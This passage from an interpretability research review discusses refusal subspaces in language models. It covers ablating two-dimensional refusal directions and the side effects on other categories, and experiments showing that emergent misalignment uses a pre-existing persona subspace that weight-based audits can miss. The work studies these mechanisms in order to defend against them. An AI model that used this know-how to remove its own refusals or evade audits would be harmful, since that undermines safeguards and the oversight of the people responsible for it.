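which for equal dimensions is the average squared cosine of the principal angles. One might expect alignment and harmful training to use the same subspace in opposite ways, since reversing the sign of an update does not change its subspace. Instead, the mathematics update overlapped most with the harmful update in the aligned models, and with the safety update in the safety-tuned models.

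The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts.

These results are good evidence against protecting safety by filtering the leading directions of a weight update, but they don't establish the stronger conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. Measuring the overlap between dominant subspaces cannot rule out a weak direction with a large effect. For example, two 50-dimensional subspaces that differ in only one direction have an overlap of 0.98, even if that direction controls every refusal.

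### Projecting out shared and private parts

Such directions do exist for refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) could control refusals with a single direction. Starting from that work, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) ask in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* whether the subspaces for different kinds of refusal can be changed independently.

They found a two-dimensional subspace for each of five categories of request, such as deception and copyright. They then removed one category's subspace and measured the change in the refusal margin, the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the effects were 147 to 319 times as large as those of random two-dimensional subspaces. But they were not confined to the target. At one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, the mean sizes of the changes were:

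| Dimensions removed | Targeted category | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Removing a category's three-dimensional subspace affected the other categories more than the intended one. The geometric overlap between two categories' subspaces predicted these side effects only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.24. Removing category A's subspace could also affect category B much more than removing B's affected A, and overlap cannot predict this difference because it is symmetric. The side effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace lay close to the directions most related to the choice between refusing and complying.

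To find out what caused the side effects, Sharma and colleagues split pairs of subspaces into shared and private parts, then removed each part separately. They paired directions using principal angles and counted a pair, $p$ and $q$, as shared if the angle between them was at most 60 degrees. The shared direction is their average, proportional to $p + q$. The private part of each subspace is what remains after projecting out the shared directions.

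In Llama 3 8B, the subspaces for deception and sexual content had one shared direction. Removing it changed the refusal margins of the two categories by 0.88 and 0.91. Removing the part of the sexual-content subspace that it did not share with deception had a larger effect, about 2.65.

The split also has a flaw that limits what the experiment can show. When both pairs of directions count as shared, the two "private" parts are the same subspace, because projecting out $p + q$ leaves $(p - q)/2$ of $p$ and $(q - p)/2$ of $q$, which lie on the same line. Consistent with this, removing one private part gave 1.68 and 2.30 for deception and harmful requests in Llama, and removing the other gave 1.67 and 2.27. It would be better to define the private part of $p$ as its component perpendicular to $q$, and the private part of $q$ as its component perpendicular to $p$. These components lie on different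 lines whenever $p$ and $q$ do.

### Emergent misalignment and an existing subspace

Fine-tuning may have created a model-specific direction or strengthened one that the base model already had. This question arises for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the directions responsible for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

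He gave the model identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker, and took an SVD of the differences in activations. Since the text was the same, the differences reflected the description of the speaker. He repeated this in four subject areas and obtained a four-dimensional persona subspace for each. Their average overlap was 0.513, or 657 times the value for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style overlapped across subjects even more, at 0.801, which makes that ratio less informative than it looks. The overlap between the common persona subspace and the common style subspace is more useful. It was only 0.182, so the persona subspace was mostly something other than style.

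Nadaf then changed the subspace at different stages and measured the share of misaligned answers:

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector of equal length |
| Remove it after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | No reduction with a random subspace |
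| Block weight updates along it | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without blocking |

The second row is strong evidence that the subspace is sufficient to produce misalignment, because the original model had no harmful fine-tuning. The subspace was also necessary for misalignment to develop in this experiment, but about two thirds of the misalignment remained when the subspace was removed afterwards.

Removing these directions during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and Nadaf's measure of that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from representing a bad character at all, not just from extending bad behaviour from one subject to others. His random control matched the number of dimensions removed but not the amount of activity they carried, so it probably disturbed the model much less.

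In the last row of the table, blocking weight updates along the subspace had no effect, although removing the same subspace from the activations had a large one. This is a reason for caution about methods based on weight differences. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact, but weight changes elsewhere can alter the activity along a direction without writing to it directly. Nadaf also subtracted the persona component from the weight updates after training. The component made up only 0.3 per cent of the total change, so an auditor who kept only the largest singular component could easily discard it. Removing it did not reduce misalignment.

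Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice all shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. GSVD might well mark this direction as specific to each fine-tuned model when compared with the parent, even though the parent already used it. The direction would not identify which kind of bad advice the model had learned. Nadaf ran all his own experiments on one instruction-tuned model, so they don't show whether pretraining or later alignment created the subspace.
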